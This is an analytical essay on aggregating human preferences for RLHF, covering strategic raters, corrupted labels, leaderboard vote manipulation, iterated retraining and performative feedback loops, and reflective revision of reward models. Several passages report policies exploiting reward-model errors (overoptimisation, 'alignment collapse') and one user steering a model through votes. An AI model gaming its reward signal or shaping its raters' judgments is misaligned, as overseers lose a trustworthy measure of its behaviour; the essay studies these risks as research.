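In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) reward accurate workers with more influence instead of money. The workers judge statements such as whether a road is congested. They start with equal weight, and the platform adjusts their weights once road sensors show who was right. Hao and Duan prove that honest reporting is then the best strategy. Over $T$ rounds, the total shortfall compared with relying on the most accurate worker grows only with $\sqrt{T}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the platform took the median judgment instead, the average shortfall might not shrink,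 because the most accurate worker would never gain extra weight. The method works only for judgments of fact, because no sensor can show how much a medical assistant should value warmth.

Developers can also mix in questions whose answers they already know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) gave 90 annotators nine tasks each, including two such questions, and paid a bonus for getting both right. Annotators who got both right were also more accurate on the other seven tasks. This helps against carelessness, but it gives a careful rater with an agenda little reason to be honest about contested cases. *Users as Annotators* (2025) applies a similar idea to the public, giving more weight to users who prefer the answers of a model known to be better. This could also reduce the influence of people with unusual but sincere tastes.

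### Treating false reports as damaged data

Other researchers ignore raters' motives and assume that somebody has corrupted some of the labels. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a separate shift $\delta_j$ to the reward gap in each comparison $j$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B + \delta_j)$$

They assume that most of these shifts are zero. A label that conflicts sharply with the rest can then get a large shift instead of distorting the rewards. Unlike a single error rate for the whole dataset, this can account for deliberate lies about particular comparisons.

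The assumption that corruption is rare matters because if most of the labels on a narrow topic come from people who tell the same lie, the honest labels will look corrupted. A sincere minority can look corrupted for the same reason. Strategyproof methods avoid this problem because they don't have to decide who is lying, but they only protect against people who respond to incentives. Someone who wants to wreck the model and doesn't mind getting a bad one may lie anyway.

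### Which raters would try it?

Paid raters have limited opportunity to steer the model. They usually judge pairs that somebody else chose, and each contributes a small part of the data. Many also have little reason to care about the finished policy. But people in other kinds of work do misreport, for influence as well as for money. Hao and Duan give the example of weather forecasters, who may exaggerate the chance of rain to gain more influence over a platform's final prediction. They also cite evidence that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, gave false answers to screening questions to get better-paid work. Such lies distort who does the rating, even if the ratings are honest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that annotators may start to act strategically once they understand how developers combine their answers.

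Public feedback is easier to manipulate because anyone can give it and people can choose what to judge. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user's upvotes and downvotes could lastingly change a model's behaviour for all its users, including what it stated as fact. The risk to a given product depends on how its developer filters and combines the votes.

Some training methods limit how much raters can steer the model by misreporting. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves that, for one method, the number of preferences an adversary must control to have a significant effect grows with the square root of the number of users. With a hundred times as many users, the adversary needs ten times as many preferences, which is harder to arrange but only a tenth as large a share of the total.

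Companies have a motive to influence public rankings of AI models. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated strategic voting using about 100,000 real votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Many models could rise two or three places if less than 2% of votes were strategic, and some could rise much further at about 10%. These simulations are not evidence that anyone has voted this way, but they show that the weakness comes from the scoring rule. The Bradley-Terry model ranks by average win rate, so an AI model's position depends partly on votes about its rivals. Reward models trained on pooled comparisons use the same rule.

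Organised groups are the hardest case. On a single scale like the one for caution, using the median protects well against them, because no group can lie in a way that benefits all its members. But a group can still shift the median by adding members. If two more people who want a 6 join the three original raters, the median rises to 6. The reports alone don't show whether they are new people or extra accounts belonging to the third rater, so developers have to check identities.

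With several features, groups can also trade votes. In the example with three features, two of the three groups could agree to support each other's favourite. The policy would then maximise both of those features, and each member of the two groups would get 5 instead of −3, while each member of the remaining group would drop from −3 to −7. The average across all raters would rise from −3 to 1, so a developer who discovered the deal would still have to decide whether to undo it.

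## Does repeated retraining converge when judgments stay fixed, and when they move?

As training changes the policy's answers, the reward model may score them inaccurately, because raters never judged answers like them. Developers respond with *iterated RLHF*, in which they collect verdicts on the new answers, retrain the reward model, train the policy again, and repeat.

Iterated RLHF is not guaranteed to converge, unlike the formal model of reflective equilibrium. Each round produces new answers, and the raters' standard may have changed since the previous round.

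### A judge that never changes

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining against fixed judgments. They replaced human raters with a reward model of 7 billion parameters, whose fixed scores also served as the measure of an answer's true quality. In each of four rounds, a policy with 410 million parameters wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the large model picked the better one. A smaller reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, was trained on these choices and then scored the policy's answers during the policy's training.

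Overoptimisation shrank from round to round. In the first round, the policy's true score eventually fell below zero as training moved it far from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies trained from the same starting point kept true scores above zero even when they moved just as far. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every design that Wolf and colleagues tried.

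Training each reward model on the verdicts from all rounds worked better than training it on only the newest verdicts or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds. By round four, the full set was four times as large as either alternative, so its advantage may come from quantity. The fixed-size sample also contained old and new verdicts but did only slightly better than the newest verdicts alone, which supports this explanation.

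Restarting the policy from its original version in every round also helped. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it could not recover from earlier overoptimisation, and its average true score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. A policy started from a blend of old and new policies partly recovered, and did better with the larger reward model.

These are small models, and the judge is easier to learn from than people are, because its judgments don't vary through carelessness, fatigue or changes of opinion. The experiment is therefore close to a best case. Some overoptimisation still remained, which suggests that holding the judge fixed isn't enough to remove it, at least within four rounds.

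### How retraining can go wrong with a fixed judge

A simple reward model can keep a policy from converging even if the raters' judgments stay fixed. Suppose raters think the ideal answer is 500 words long, and like an answer less the further it is from that length. The reward model can't represent an ideal length. It can learn only that longer is better or that shorter is better, and by how much.

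Suppose raters like answers of 500 words best, and the policy's answers start at 300. Among answers of about 300 words, raters prefer the longer ones, so the reward model favours length and the policy's answers grow. If training is gentle, they might grow to 400 words, then 450, then 475. Under stronger training, they jump to 700 words. Raters then prefer shorter answers, so the retrained reward model favours shorter answers too, and the length returns to 300. It can alternate between 300 and 700 indefinitely. Under even stronger training, the lengths run 300, 800, 50 and 1,175, moving further from 500 each time.

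*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses a related failure. The policy exploits an error in the reward model, and its outputs then become training data for the next one, which can reinforce the error. In small simulations, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality.

To address this, they train the policy to account for how its outputs will change the next reward model. They report that this produced better answers than ordinary iterated RLHF in a test with a language model of about a billion parameters. But their analysis also shows that this training gives the policy extra reward for outputs that lead the next reward model to overrate them. The approach seems safest where the judge will catch the policy's mistakes, and Wen and colleagues found that hurried human evaluators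 often miss them.

### When raters respond to the model

People who read a chatbot's answers every day may come to expect answers like them. Similarly, when a bank predicts that a customer will default and charges her a higher interest rate, it makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if making it changes the outcome it predicts.

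In their framework, $\theta$ stands for a model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that people produce once developers have deployed that model. Each round of retraining finds the model that best fits the data produced under the previous one:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on a data point $z$. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. Such a model is a fixed point of retraining, so developers have no reason to retrain again.

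Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, under three conditions:

- The loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex. As the parameters change, it curves upwards everywhere by at least an amount $\gamma$, so it has exactly one lowest point.
- The loss is $\beta$-smooth. When a data point moves by one unit, the slope of the loss changes by at most $\beta$. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty weight in RLHF.)
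- The data's sensitivity to the model, $\varepsilon$, is less than $\gamma/\beta$. Sensitivity is the furthest that the data can move, on average, when the model's parameters move by one unit.

The proof compares two models a distance $d$ apart. The data they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the gradients of the two losses differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Because each loss has curvature of at least $\gamma$, their minima, which are the retrained models, are at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$ apart. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below one, each round multiplies the distance between the models by at most that factor, and retraining converges to the same model from every starting point.

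### A worked feedback loop

Let $\theta$ be the amount of reassurance in a medical assistant's answers. Raters who have never used the assistant want an amount of 1. Using it shifts what they want to $1 + \varepsilon\theta$, where $\theta$ is the amount they have grown used to. In each round, developers collect verdicts and fit the raters' current ideal exactly:

$$\theta_{t+1} = 1 + \varepsilon\,\theta_t$$

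With squared-error loss, $\gamma = \beta$, so the theorem requires $\varepsilon < 1$. Each case in the table starts with an assistant that offers no reassurance.

| Influence $\varepsilon$ | First four rounds | Eventual result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Stays at 1 |
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | Approaches 2 |
| 1.2 | 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 | Grows without limit |
| −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | Approaches 0.67 |

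The stable value is $1/(1-\varepsilon)$, so an influence of $\varepsilon = 0.5$ gives 2, twice what raters would want if they had never used the assistant. The developers would see nothing wrong, because the changes get smaller each round and the final model matches what its raters say they want. Convergence therefore doesn't show that the model has learned the raters' original judgment.

With an influence of 1.2, the formula gives a stable value of −5. Retraining stays at −5 only if it starts there, and from any other starting point it moves further away. If raters tire of whatever the assistant gives them, the influence is negative and the loop settles below their original ideal.

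Pooling old verdicts with new ones slows convergence but doesn't change the limit. With an influence of 0.5, a model fitted to the newest verdicts reaches 1.998 after ten rounds, while a model fitted to the average of all verdicts so far reaches 1.65. Both converge to 2.

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons. Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that a model trained with the logistic loss follows this kind of loop if its predictions shift people's log odds in proportion. Suppose raters would choose answer A over B 75% of the time without any influence, a reward gap of 1.1. If each point of gap in the deployed model adds half a point to the raters' own gap, repeated retraining doubles the gap to 2.2, and raters choose A 90% of the time. The reward model also predicts 90%, so it is perfectly calibrated to judgments it helped create.

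As with Bob and Diana, the numbers alone don't show whether raters changed their minds for a good reason, such as learning that most headaches are harmless.

### Stable is not the same as best

One might hope to avoid this by looking for the model with the lowest loss on the data it produces, which Perdomo and colleagues call *performatively optimal*. Their example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin would land heads 70% of the time without any influence, and each percentage point the forecast is above 50% adds a fifth of a point to the chance of heads.

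The stable forecast is 75%, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. But forecasting about 83% gives the lowest squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the error by more than misstating the odds raises it. Choosing a reward model in this way would likewise favor models that make raters easier to predict, even if they describe those raters less accurately.

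Stability is also easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that developers can test whether a model is stable by retraining it once on its own data. To confirm that it is optimal, they would have to know how people would respond to every other model they could have deployed.

### Why the theorem doesn't cover neural reward models

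A neural network's loss isn't strongly convex, because it doesn't have a single lowest point. Swapping two internal units, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the scores. The Bradley-Terry loss is also flat in one direction, because it depends only on the differences between scores. A penalty on large parameters can remove this flatness in a simple linear model, but it doesn't generally leave a network with only one lowest point.

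The sensitivity condition is doubtful too. If a policy gives whichever answer scores higher, a tiny change to two nearly equal scores can change which answer everyone reads. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, describe similar jumps in medicine, where doctors treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. The penalty that keeps a policy near its starting model softens such jumps but doesn't guarantee that $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

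The theorem also assumes that developers see every outcome of the deployed model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining can lose its guarantee when developers see outcomes only for the cases a model accepted. A bank, for example, learns about repayment only from people it lent to. Similarly, in iterated RLHF, if the reward model wrongly gives some kind of answer a low score, the policy stops writing it, and raters get no further chance to correct the mistake.

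Reward models may still converge, because Perdomo and colleagues prove only that retraining *can* fail when any one of the conditions is missing. But when a real system seems to converge, the theorem does not guarantee that it would converge to the same model from a different starting point.

In some cases no stable model exists. Suppose raters prefer whichever of two answers the assistant isn't currently giving. A model fitted to their judgments predicts that they want A, so the assistant gives A, and the raters then prefer B. Repeated retraining alternates between A and B forever.

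Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting developers deploy a random mixture of models. Here they could alternate between two models that both predict close to 50%, one slightly favouring A and the other B. Across the mixture, raters prefer each answer half the time, and no single model would predict their combined verdicts noticeably better. Such a mixture always exists if the loss is convex, however strongly the models influence people. But convexity again excludes neural networks, and in the worst case the number of deployments needed grows with the number of parameters.

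### Recovering the original judgment

If influence works as simply as in the reassurance example, developers can calculate the original ideal from three successive models. Hardt's method first calculates the influence by dividing the second change between models by the first. For models at 1, 1.5 and 1.75, the changes are 0.5 and 0.25, so the influence is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. The original ideal is the second model's value minus the influence times the first model's value, or $1.5 - 0.5 \times 1 = 1$. The method works even when retraining diverges. For example, the values 1, 2.2 and 3.64 give an influence of 1.2 and an original ideal of 1.

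The calculation relies on the influence and the original ideal both staying constant. Raters whose ideal moved from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 for reasons unrelated to the assistant would produce the same three models. The calculation would then give an influence that doesn't exist and an original ideal that the raters no longer hold. Hardt notes that successive changes no longer identify the influence once either quantity varies over time.

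Hardt also shows that developers can make retraining converge under strong influence by penalising large predictions. With a penalty of strength $\delta$, each round of the example becomes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \frac{1 + \varepsilon\,\theta_t}{1+\delta}.$$

When the influence is 1.2, the loop settles at 3.33 with a penalty of 0.5 and at 1.25 with a penalty of 1, so the developers' choice of penalty now determines how reassuring the assistant becomes. Hardt accepts that the size of the result is arbitrary but argues that its direction is not. If the influence is the same for every item, retraining preserves the original ranking. For example, when 90% of what determines a click is a platform's own ranking and 10% is the item's quality, suitably controlled retraining still ends up ranking items by quality.

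That is encouraging for reward models, since they are mostly used to rank answers. But influence may well be stronger for some qualities than for others. Suppose raters originally value accuracy at 1 and warmth at 0.6. The model's influence on these values is 0.2 for accuracy and 0.6 for warmth, perhaps because people get used to a warm tone more easily. By Hardt's formula for uneven influence, the stable values are $1/0.8 = 1.25$ for accuracy and $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ for warmth. Raters now value warmth more than accuracy, even though both influences were below 1 and retraining converged.

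### Keeping some data outside the loop

Developers can weaken the loop by collecting some of their data from people whom the model hasn't influenced. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) generalises the convergence theorem to this situation. If at least a share $\alpha$ of the data doesn't respond to the model, the condition relaxes to

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{(1-\alpha)\,\beta}.$$

In the reassurance example with an influence of 1.2, suppose a quarter of the verdicts come from people who have never used the assistant and still want an amount of 1. The effective influence falls to $0.75 \times 1.2 = 0.9$, so retraining now converges, but to 10. It converges to 2.5 if half the verdicts come from such people, and to about 1.14 if nine tenths do. Retraining therefore needs far fewer verdicts from such people to converge at all than to converge near the original judgment of 1.

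*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which users pick the outputs they like from a generative model, developers retrain the model on those picks, and users' preferences drift towards what the model produces. If developers train only on the picks, and one option has a large enough head start, the model ends up producing only that option and users come to want it. Which option takes over depends on the loop's starting point.

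Wei and colleagues prove that if developers instead mix in enough fixed reference data each round, every starting point leads to the same equilibrium. Their proof requires more than 99.7% of the training data to come from the fixed source, even when users choose only moderately sharply between options ($\tau = 1$ in their model). They note that their bounds describe the worst case, and far less fixed data was enough in their experiments.

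In one experiment, simulated users picked from a model's images. When the users began by wanting aeroplanes, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95% after 20 rounds without reference data. Users who began by wanting cats drove the model towards cats. With 90% reference data, all ten kinds of picture stayed roughly equally common, whichever preference the users began with.

The simulated preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so the runs mostly show what happens when users with one strong preference keep selecting for it. With 90% reference data, the result was stable, but users' choices had little effect on what the model produced, and whoever chose the reference data largely decided the outcome.

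### When the standard moves by itself

Raters' standards can also drift for reasons unrelated to the system they are judging. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, looked for such drift among 63 researchers at Duke University. Each researcher scored six AI-generated research ideas and one idea from a recent human-written paper in their field. In a second wave, typically about three weeks later, the human-written idea appeared again, without warning, as a control.

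Between the waves, Zhang and colleagues fitted an AI evaluator to the first set of scores. Its error on ideas held back from training was 1.86, compared with 15.35 for a version that weighted all eight criteria equally. The fitted evaluator then chose six ideas for each person from the same pool of 100 candidates that the first six came from.

On a scale from 0 to 10, the new AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but the control idea, which hadn't changed, rose by 0.44 points. After Zhang and colleagues subtracted each person's change on the control, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points, which could easily be due to chance. Without the control, a developer would normally credit the evaluator with the 0.29-point gain.

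The result is a good argument for including a control, but weak evidence that standards drifted. The 95% confidence interval for the control's rise runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general rise. Individual scores varied so much between waves that a study would need around 200 people to detect a rise of this size reliably. The correction also adds the control's noise to the final estimate, whose interval of −0.77 to 0.45 doesn't rule out a real gain of 0.29.

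The AI ideas that appeared in both waves give a further reason for doubt. On average, 2.78 of each person's six ideas were repeats. The other ideas improved by 0.57 points, but the overall gain was only 0.29, so the repeats' scores can hardly have changed. If the researchers had become more lenient about everything, those scores should have risen too. But the evaluator may have kept some ideas because they got luckily high scores in the first wave. Such scores tend to fall when ideas are rated again, which could have hidden a rise.

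Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight the researchers gave to each criterion, such as originality or clarity. If only the researchers' leniency changed, that matters less for reward models trained on comparisons, because a more lenient rater still prefers the same answer. A shift in the weights could change which answer a rater prefers, and a study of this size could miss a modest shift.

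### Learning from preferences that change

When preferences change, developers can give recent verdicts more weight. *Direct preference optimisation* trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) adapts it by discounting older comparisons. The adapted method beat the standard one in a simulation with 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps, where preferences changed and then stayed the same for the final third of the steps. It was also tested on Llama 2, a language model from 2023, under several kinds and strengths of preference drift.

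Discounting old verdicts makes the remaining errors larger. If a comparison loses 5% of its weight at each step, the 2,000 comparisons in a data set like that one have a combined weight of about 400. If the judge never changes, discounting throws away useful evidence, and Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping all the data. How best to treat old verdicts depends on whether the raters' standard has changed, which may be impossible to tell from the verdicts alone if each round covers different answers.

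Discounting also treats every change in judgment as one to follow. In the reassurance example, it would bring the model to 2 sooner than pooling would. If raters' standards keep moving, there may be no fixed point. Hardt proves that the effect of the starting point still fades with retraining in that case, provided the model's influence stays weak enough, and that if the standards move in a regular cycle, the model settles into a cycle too.

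Developers could find out more by showing raters the same pairs of answers in every round, as Zhang and colleagues did with their control idea. They would need to assign the raters randomly to two groups and have only one group use the system between rounds. Using the system can't explain a change that appears in both groups, but it probably explains one that appears only among users. Developers could then ask what those users had learned from the system.

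## How can a reward model and human verdicts be revised together, and which verdicts should stay fixed?

In standard RLHF, nobody asks raters why they changed their minds. A verdict goes into the dataset, and if the reward model later conflicts with it, the rater never finds out. In reflective equilibrium, by contrast, the person who made a judgment also reconsiders it.

Some researchers have proposed or built systems that ask people to reconsider their verdicts. Their work suggests that this can make a reward model more accurate. It also suggests that judging AI outputs changes people's standards, so developers who want to correct a model against human verdicts have to decide which verdicts to keep fixed.

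### Alignment as wide reflective equilibrium

Brophy (2025) argues in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* that language model developers have arrived at something close to wide reflective equilibrium without intending to. He matches the parts of this philosophical method to parts of the training process.

| Part of the method | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|
| Initial judgments | The raw text a model first learns from, and unprompted user feedback |
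| Considered judgments | Raters' comparisons and hand-picked example answers |
| Principles | A written constitution, the objectives in a reward model, and the habits of the trained policy |
| Background theories | Ethics, law and research on human bias, but also constitutions, system prompts and reward models |

Brophy treats constitutions (lists of principles that a developer wants a model to follow) and reward models as both principles and background theories. A reward model resembles a principle because it accounts for many verdicts at once and extends them to new cases, but it makes a poor background theory. Daniels required background theories to have independent support, and a reward model's only support comes from the verdicts it would be used to test.

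Research on how people judge is a better candidate. If psychologists show that people tend to pick whichever option is on the right, developers have a reason to distrust any verdict that changes when the options swap sides, regardless of what the verdict was.

A bigger problem with the analogy is that revision in standard training runs one way. Training resolves a conflict between a verdict and the reward model by changing the reward model, and a conflict between the reward model and the policy by changing the policy. The rater gets no feedback from either. Brophy accepts that the language model doesn't reflect and says that its designers do the reflecting, but that still leaves out the raters. If a developer deletes a rater's verdict because it clashes with the company's guidelines, the dataset becomes more coherent, but the rater still thinks what she thought before. In the trolley example,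 by contrast, the agent gave up *Switch* herself and could see what she gained by doing so.

So the comparison works better as a criticism of current practice than as a description of it. Brophy makes much the same criticism of Anthropic's Constitutional AI. In this method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a constitution, and an AI judge then supplies the preference labels. The method adjusts the model's behaviour to fit the constitution's principles but has no way to revise those principles in response to a hard case.

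### Grading changes the grader

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people may not have a settled standard for judging cases, which complicates sending cases back to them. The paper introduces EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic tests for a language model's outputs. The user chooses criteria and grades some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the tests that best match those grades. Nine practitioners tried it on a model that was supposed to pick out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets.

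The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they kept revising those criteria because of what they saw while grading. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Some participants added a criterion after seeing an unexpected kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted an existing one. For example, two people required the model to extract only proper nouns. At first they failed any output with an exception, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to pass those with mostly proper nouns. Another participant, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," had to rethink the rule about hashtags after noticing that some outputs said "#Nike" and others just "Nike".

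The two people with the proper-noun rule may have improved their standard after realising that a stray common noun does no harm. Or they may have lowered it because they got used to what the model could do, in which case the model had shifted the standard meant to correct it. Shankar and colleagues say that participants reinterpreted criteria to better fit the model's behaviour, which is consistent with both explanations.

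One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, in order to stay consistent with earlier grades. A consistency check would have scored those grades highly, even though they no longer reflected the participant's opinion.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on fixed criteria with more time, since their criteria depended on which outputs they happened to see. They compare the participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme halfway through a pile of essays and then have to go back to the start. Their claim about more time is a conjecture, because each session allowed at most 40 minutes with the tool. The participants were also developers writing tests for a product, not paid raters comparing answers. If the conjecture is right, every new version of a model could change its judges' criteria again by producing outputs they haven't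 seen.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, looked for the same drift in nutrition and mathematics teaching. Experts, lay people and five language models wrote criteria for an answer after reading only the prompt, and then again after reading an output. The criteria drifted, and they also became more alike, because all three groups started writing criteria about features present in the output.

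Agreement among raters is harder to interpret when they may all have missed the same omission. Several people who read the same answer about a headache may agree on whether it is clear and kind, because they can judge both from the text. If the answer fails to ask about a recent fall, nothing in the text reminds them that it should have. Developers can reduce this risk by asking raters what a good answer needs to contain before showing them any answers.

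### Asking people to reconsider

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built reflection into the collection of feedback. Their first study used a simulated farm where four characters each owned an orchard. The 21 participants judged whether one character was acting respectfully, using their own definitions of respectful behaviour.

Each participant began by commenting on a few varied examples. A language model then guessed which features the participant was relying on, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others to consider. The participant replied, and could judge the examples again if the exchange had changed their mind. Next, the system asked about an example it could not classify confidently. A language model given the whole conversation then served as the participant's personal reward model.

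A second study used the same procedure with nine people and dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should endanger. Both studies compared this procedure with a language model that learned from participants' comments on examples but without the reflective dialogue.

| Study | With reflection | Without reflection | People who went back to judge again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect on the farm | 68% | 59% | 7 of 21 |
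| Self-driving car | 65% | 53% | 1 of 9 |

The percentages are the model's accuracy in predicting a participant's verdicts on new cases. The farm figures weight respectful and disrespectful behaviour equally, so guessing would score 50%. The gains were 9 and 12 percentage points, but the second is imprecise (95% confidence interval 4 to 27).

Second thoughts about particular verdicts can't explain much of this, since only eight of the 30 participants went back to a verdict. A simpler explanation is that the dialogue gave the reward model people's own accounts of which features mattered to them and which didn't. A model could use that information even if nobody had changed their mind.

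The test is also partly circular. Participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, and Blair and colleagues report that the system's suggestions led several of them to revise their definition of respect. If the system suggests that collecting rubbish is respectful and a participant adopts the idea, the reward model may then correctly predict verdicts that the system helped to shape. Researchers could test how much this matters by giving different participants different suggestions and checking whether their definitions diverge.

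Reflection wasn't always more effective than collecting more labels. In the study of self-driving cars, small neural networks trained on 30 labels from each person reached 79% accuracy, well above the reflective system, which used six examples. In the farm study, similar networks reached only 59% with 30 labels, while the reflective system used four examples. A network trained on everybody's farm labels together scored 48%, no better than guessing, because people meant different things by "respectful". The dialogue seems most valuable where a word is open to interpretation and labels are scarce.

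### Revising principles against cases

Brophy proposes a method that lets hard cases change a model's constitution as well as its answers. Developers would first draft principles with help from experts, the public and existing documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They would then ask a range of people how a model should behave in specific scenarios, and compare both the principles and the judgments with ethical theories, the law and research on bias. Where these conflicted, either a principle or a judgment could change. Brophy reports no trial of the method.

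Suppose a constitution says "Keep medical answers brief and reassuring". A headache that began after a fall is a counterexample, since a reassuring answer could keep someone with a head injury at home. Most people would amend the principle, perhaps by adding "unless the message contains a warning sign". But it's unclear whether that exception would apply to someone who bumped her head on a cupboard door.

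A written precedent can help with that. If developers record the original case with the verdict and the reason for it, a later reader can ask whether the reason applies to a new case. The fall mattered because it could have caused bleeding in the skull, so a reader considering the cupboard door can ask a doctor how hard a knock has to be to cause such bleeding. If developers record only a label such as "A is better", later readers can't reason this way. Recording the reason also makes it easier to spot a bad precedent that people follow only because it came first.

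Brophy also suggests using software to score how well a model's judgments, principles and background theories cohere, and treating that score as a kind of "moral loss function". Training on such a score would be risky. If both the principles and the judgments can be revised, training may remove a contradiction by dropping whichever is easier to change, just as an engineer who could rewrite the labels could make any ranking look perfect.

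It would be safer to use the score to find conflicts for people to examine. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) thinks language models could help by spotting inconsistent judgments and producing counterexamples. He also warns that they may write polished reconciliations where people still disagree.

### A loop that can change either side

These ideas can be combined into a procedure for correcting a reward model and the human verdicts at the same time, though none of these researchers has tested the whole procedure.

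1. Choose some anchor verdicts. Beside each, write the reason for it and what kind of discovery would reopen it.
2. Fit the reward model, giving the anchors extra weight.
3. List the conflicts, meaning the verdicts that the fitted model considers unlikely.
4. Return those cases to the people who judged them, mixed with cases where the model and the rater agree. Hide the model's scores and the earlier verdicts, and vary the order of the cases and the position of the answers.
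5. Ask for a reason along with the new verdict. If the rater stands by her verdict and can support it, change the model. If she reverses it because of something other than the model's opinion, change the verdict. If she can give no reason either way, keep both of her answers as evidence of an unsettled preference.
6. Test the result on new cases, with verdicts from people who took no part in the earlier steps.

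Hiding the earlier verdicts helps stop raters from grading to stay consistent with them, as one participant in the EvalGen study did. Hiding the model's scores matters because raters who see an AI system's conclusion tend to copy its mistakes.

Three cases show how a reward model and human verdicts can each be used to revise the other. In each, a user describes a headache to a medical assistant. Answer A tells the user to see a doctor promptly, and answer B offers reassurance.

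- *Fall*: the headache began after a fall. The rater chose A, and the developers have made this verdict an anchor.
- *Screen*: the user has spent long days at a computer and mentions nothing else. The rater chose B.
- *Sudden*: the user mentions, near the end of a long message, that the pain reached its worst within a minute. The rater chose B.

Suppose the first reward model ignores the user's message and gives A and B the same reward gap in every case. With each verdict counted once, there is one for A and two for B, so the fitted gap is $\ln(1/2)$, or about −0.69, and the model gives A a one-in-three chance each time. This conflicts most clearly with the verdict in *Fall*. When the rater sees that case again, she still chooses A and says that a head injury needs checking. She also stands by B in *Screen*, where she sees no sign of anything serious. Her verdicts are consistent and she can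 explain the difference, so the model has to change. Giving *Fall* more weight wouldn't have helped, because it would have pushed the model towards A in *Screen* too.

The developers give the model a new input, which records whether the message contains a warning sign from a standard medical list. The list is a background theory in Daniels's sense, since doctors had reasons for it that are unrelated to this rater. It includes both head injury and sudden, severe onset, so *Fall* and *Sudden* now have the same reward gap. If the two opposing verdicts counted equally, that gap would be zero. But the developers count the anchor nine times, which makes the gap $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, and the model gives A a 90% chance in both cases.

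The new model fits *Fall* and *Screen* but gives the rater's verdict on *Sudden* only a 10% chance. She then sees that case again, in a different order and with the answers on opposite sides. This time she notices the line about how fast the pain came on, changes her verdict to A and explains why.

The weight on the anchor caused *Sudden* to come back, but her reason for changing her mind came from the message. If she had instead pointed out that the user had already seen a doctor that morning, B would have stood and the engineers would have had to revise the model again.

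A model with enough inputs can fit any three verdicts, so the developers still need to test it on messages it hasn't seen, such as one that mentions a fever and a stiff neck.

### Why agreed cases have to come back too

Returning only the conflicts to the raters would take less work, but the resulting agreement would be misleading. Suppose raters and the reward model are each right about 80% of 1,000 comparisons, and their errors are independent. They agree on 680 cases, including 40 where both are wrong, and disagree on 320. The developers return those 320 to the raters, who are again right 80% of the time, regardless of their first verdicts.

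Agreement between the raters and the model rises from 68% to 84%, although the model hasn't changed. The share of correct verdicts also rises, from 80% to about 90%. But the number of cases where the raters and the model make the same mistake rises from 40 to 72, because 32 correct verdicts have flipped to match the model's errors. The original 40 remain undetected because nobody looks at them again.

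Returning some of the agreed cases gives raters a chance to find those shared mistakes. Asking raters for their reasons should also catch some of the 32, since a rater who has made a mistake is less likely to have a good explanation.

### Which verdicts deserve protection?

The result of revising a reward model and human verdicts together depends on which verdicts stay fixed. Developers could fix the verdicts that people repeat when asked again, those that most raters share, those of experts, or those that raters feel sure about.

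Asking a rater the same question repeatedly is the most direct test of whether she holds a verdict firmly, but it takes many repeats. A rater who gives her usual answer 86% of the time, as on the harder kidney choices, has a 47% chance of giving it five times in a row, so a rule requiring five matching answers would still accept almost half of these verdicts. Repetition also can't detect lasting influence, such as a chatbot's effect on moral views.

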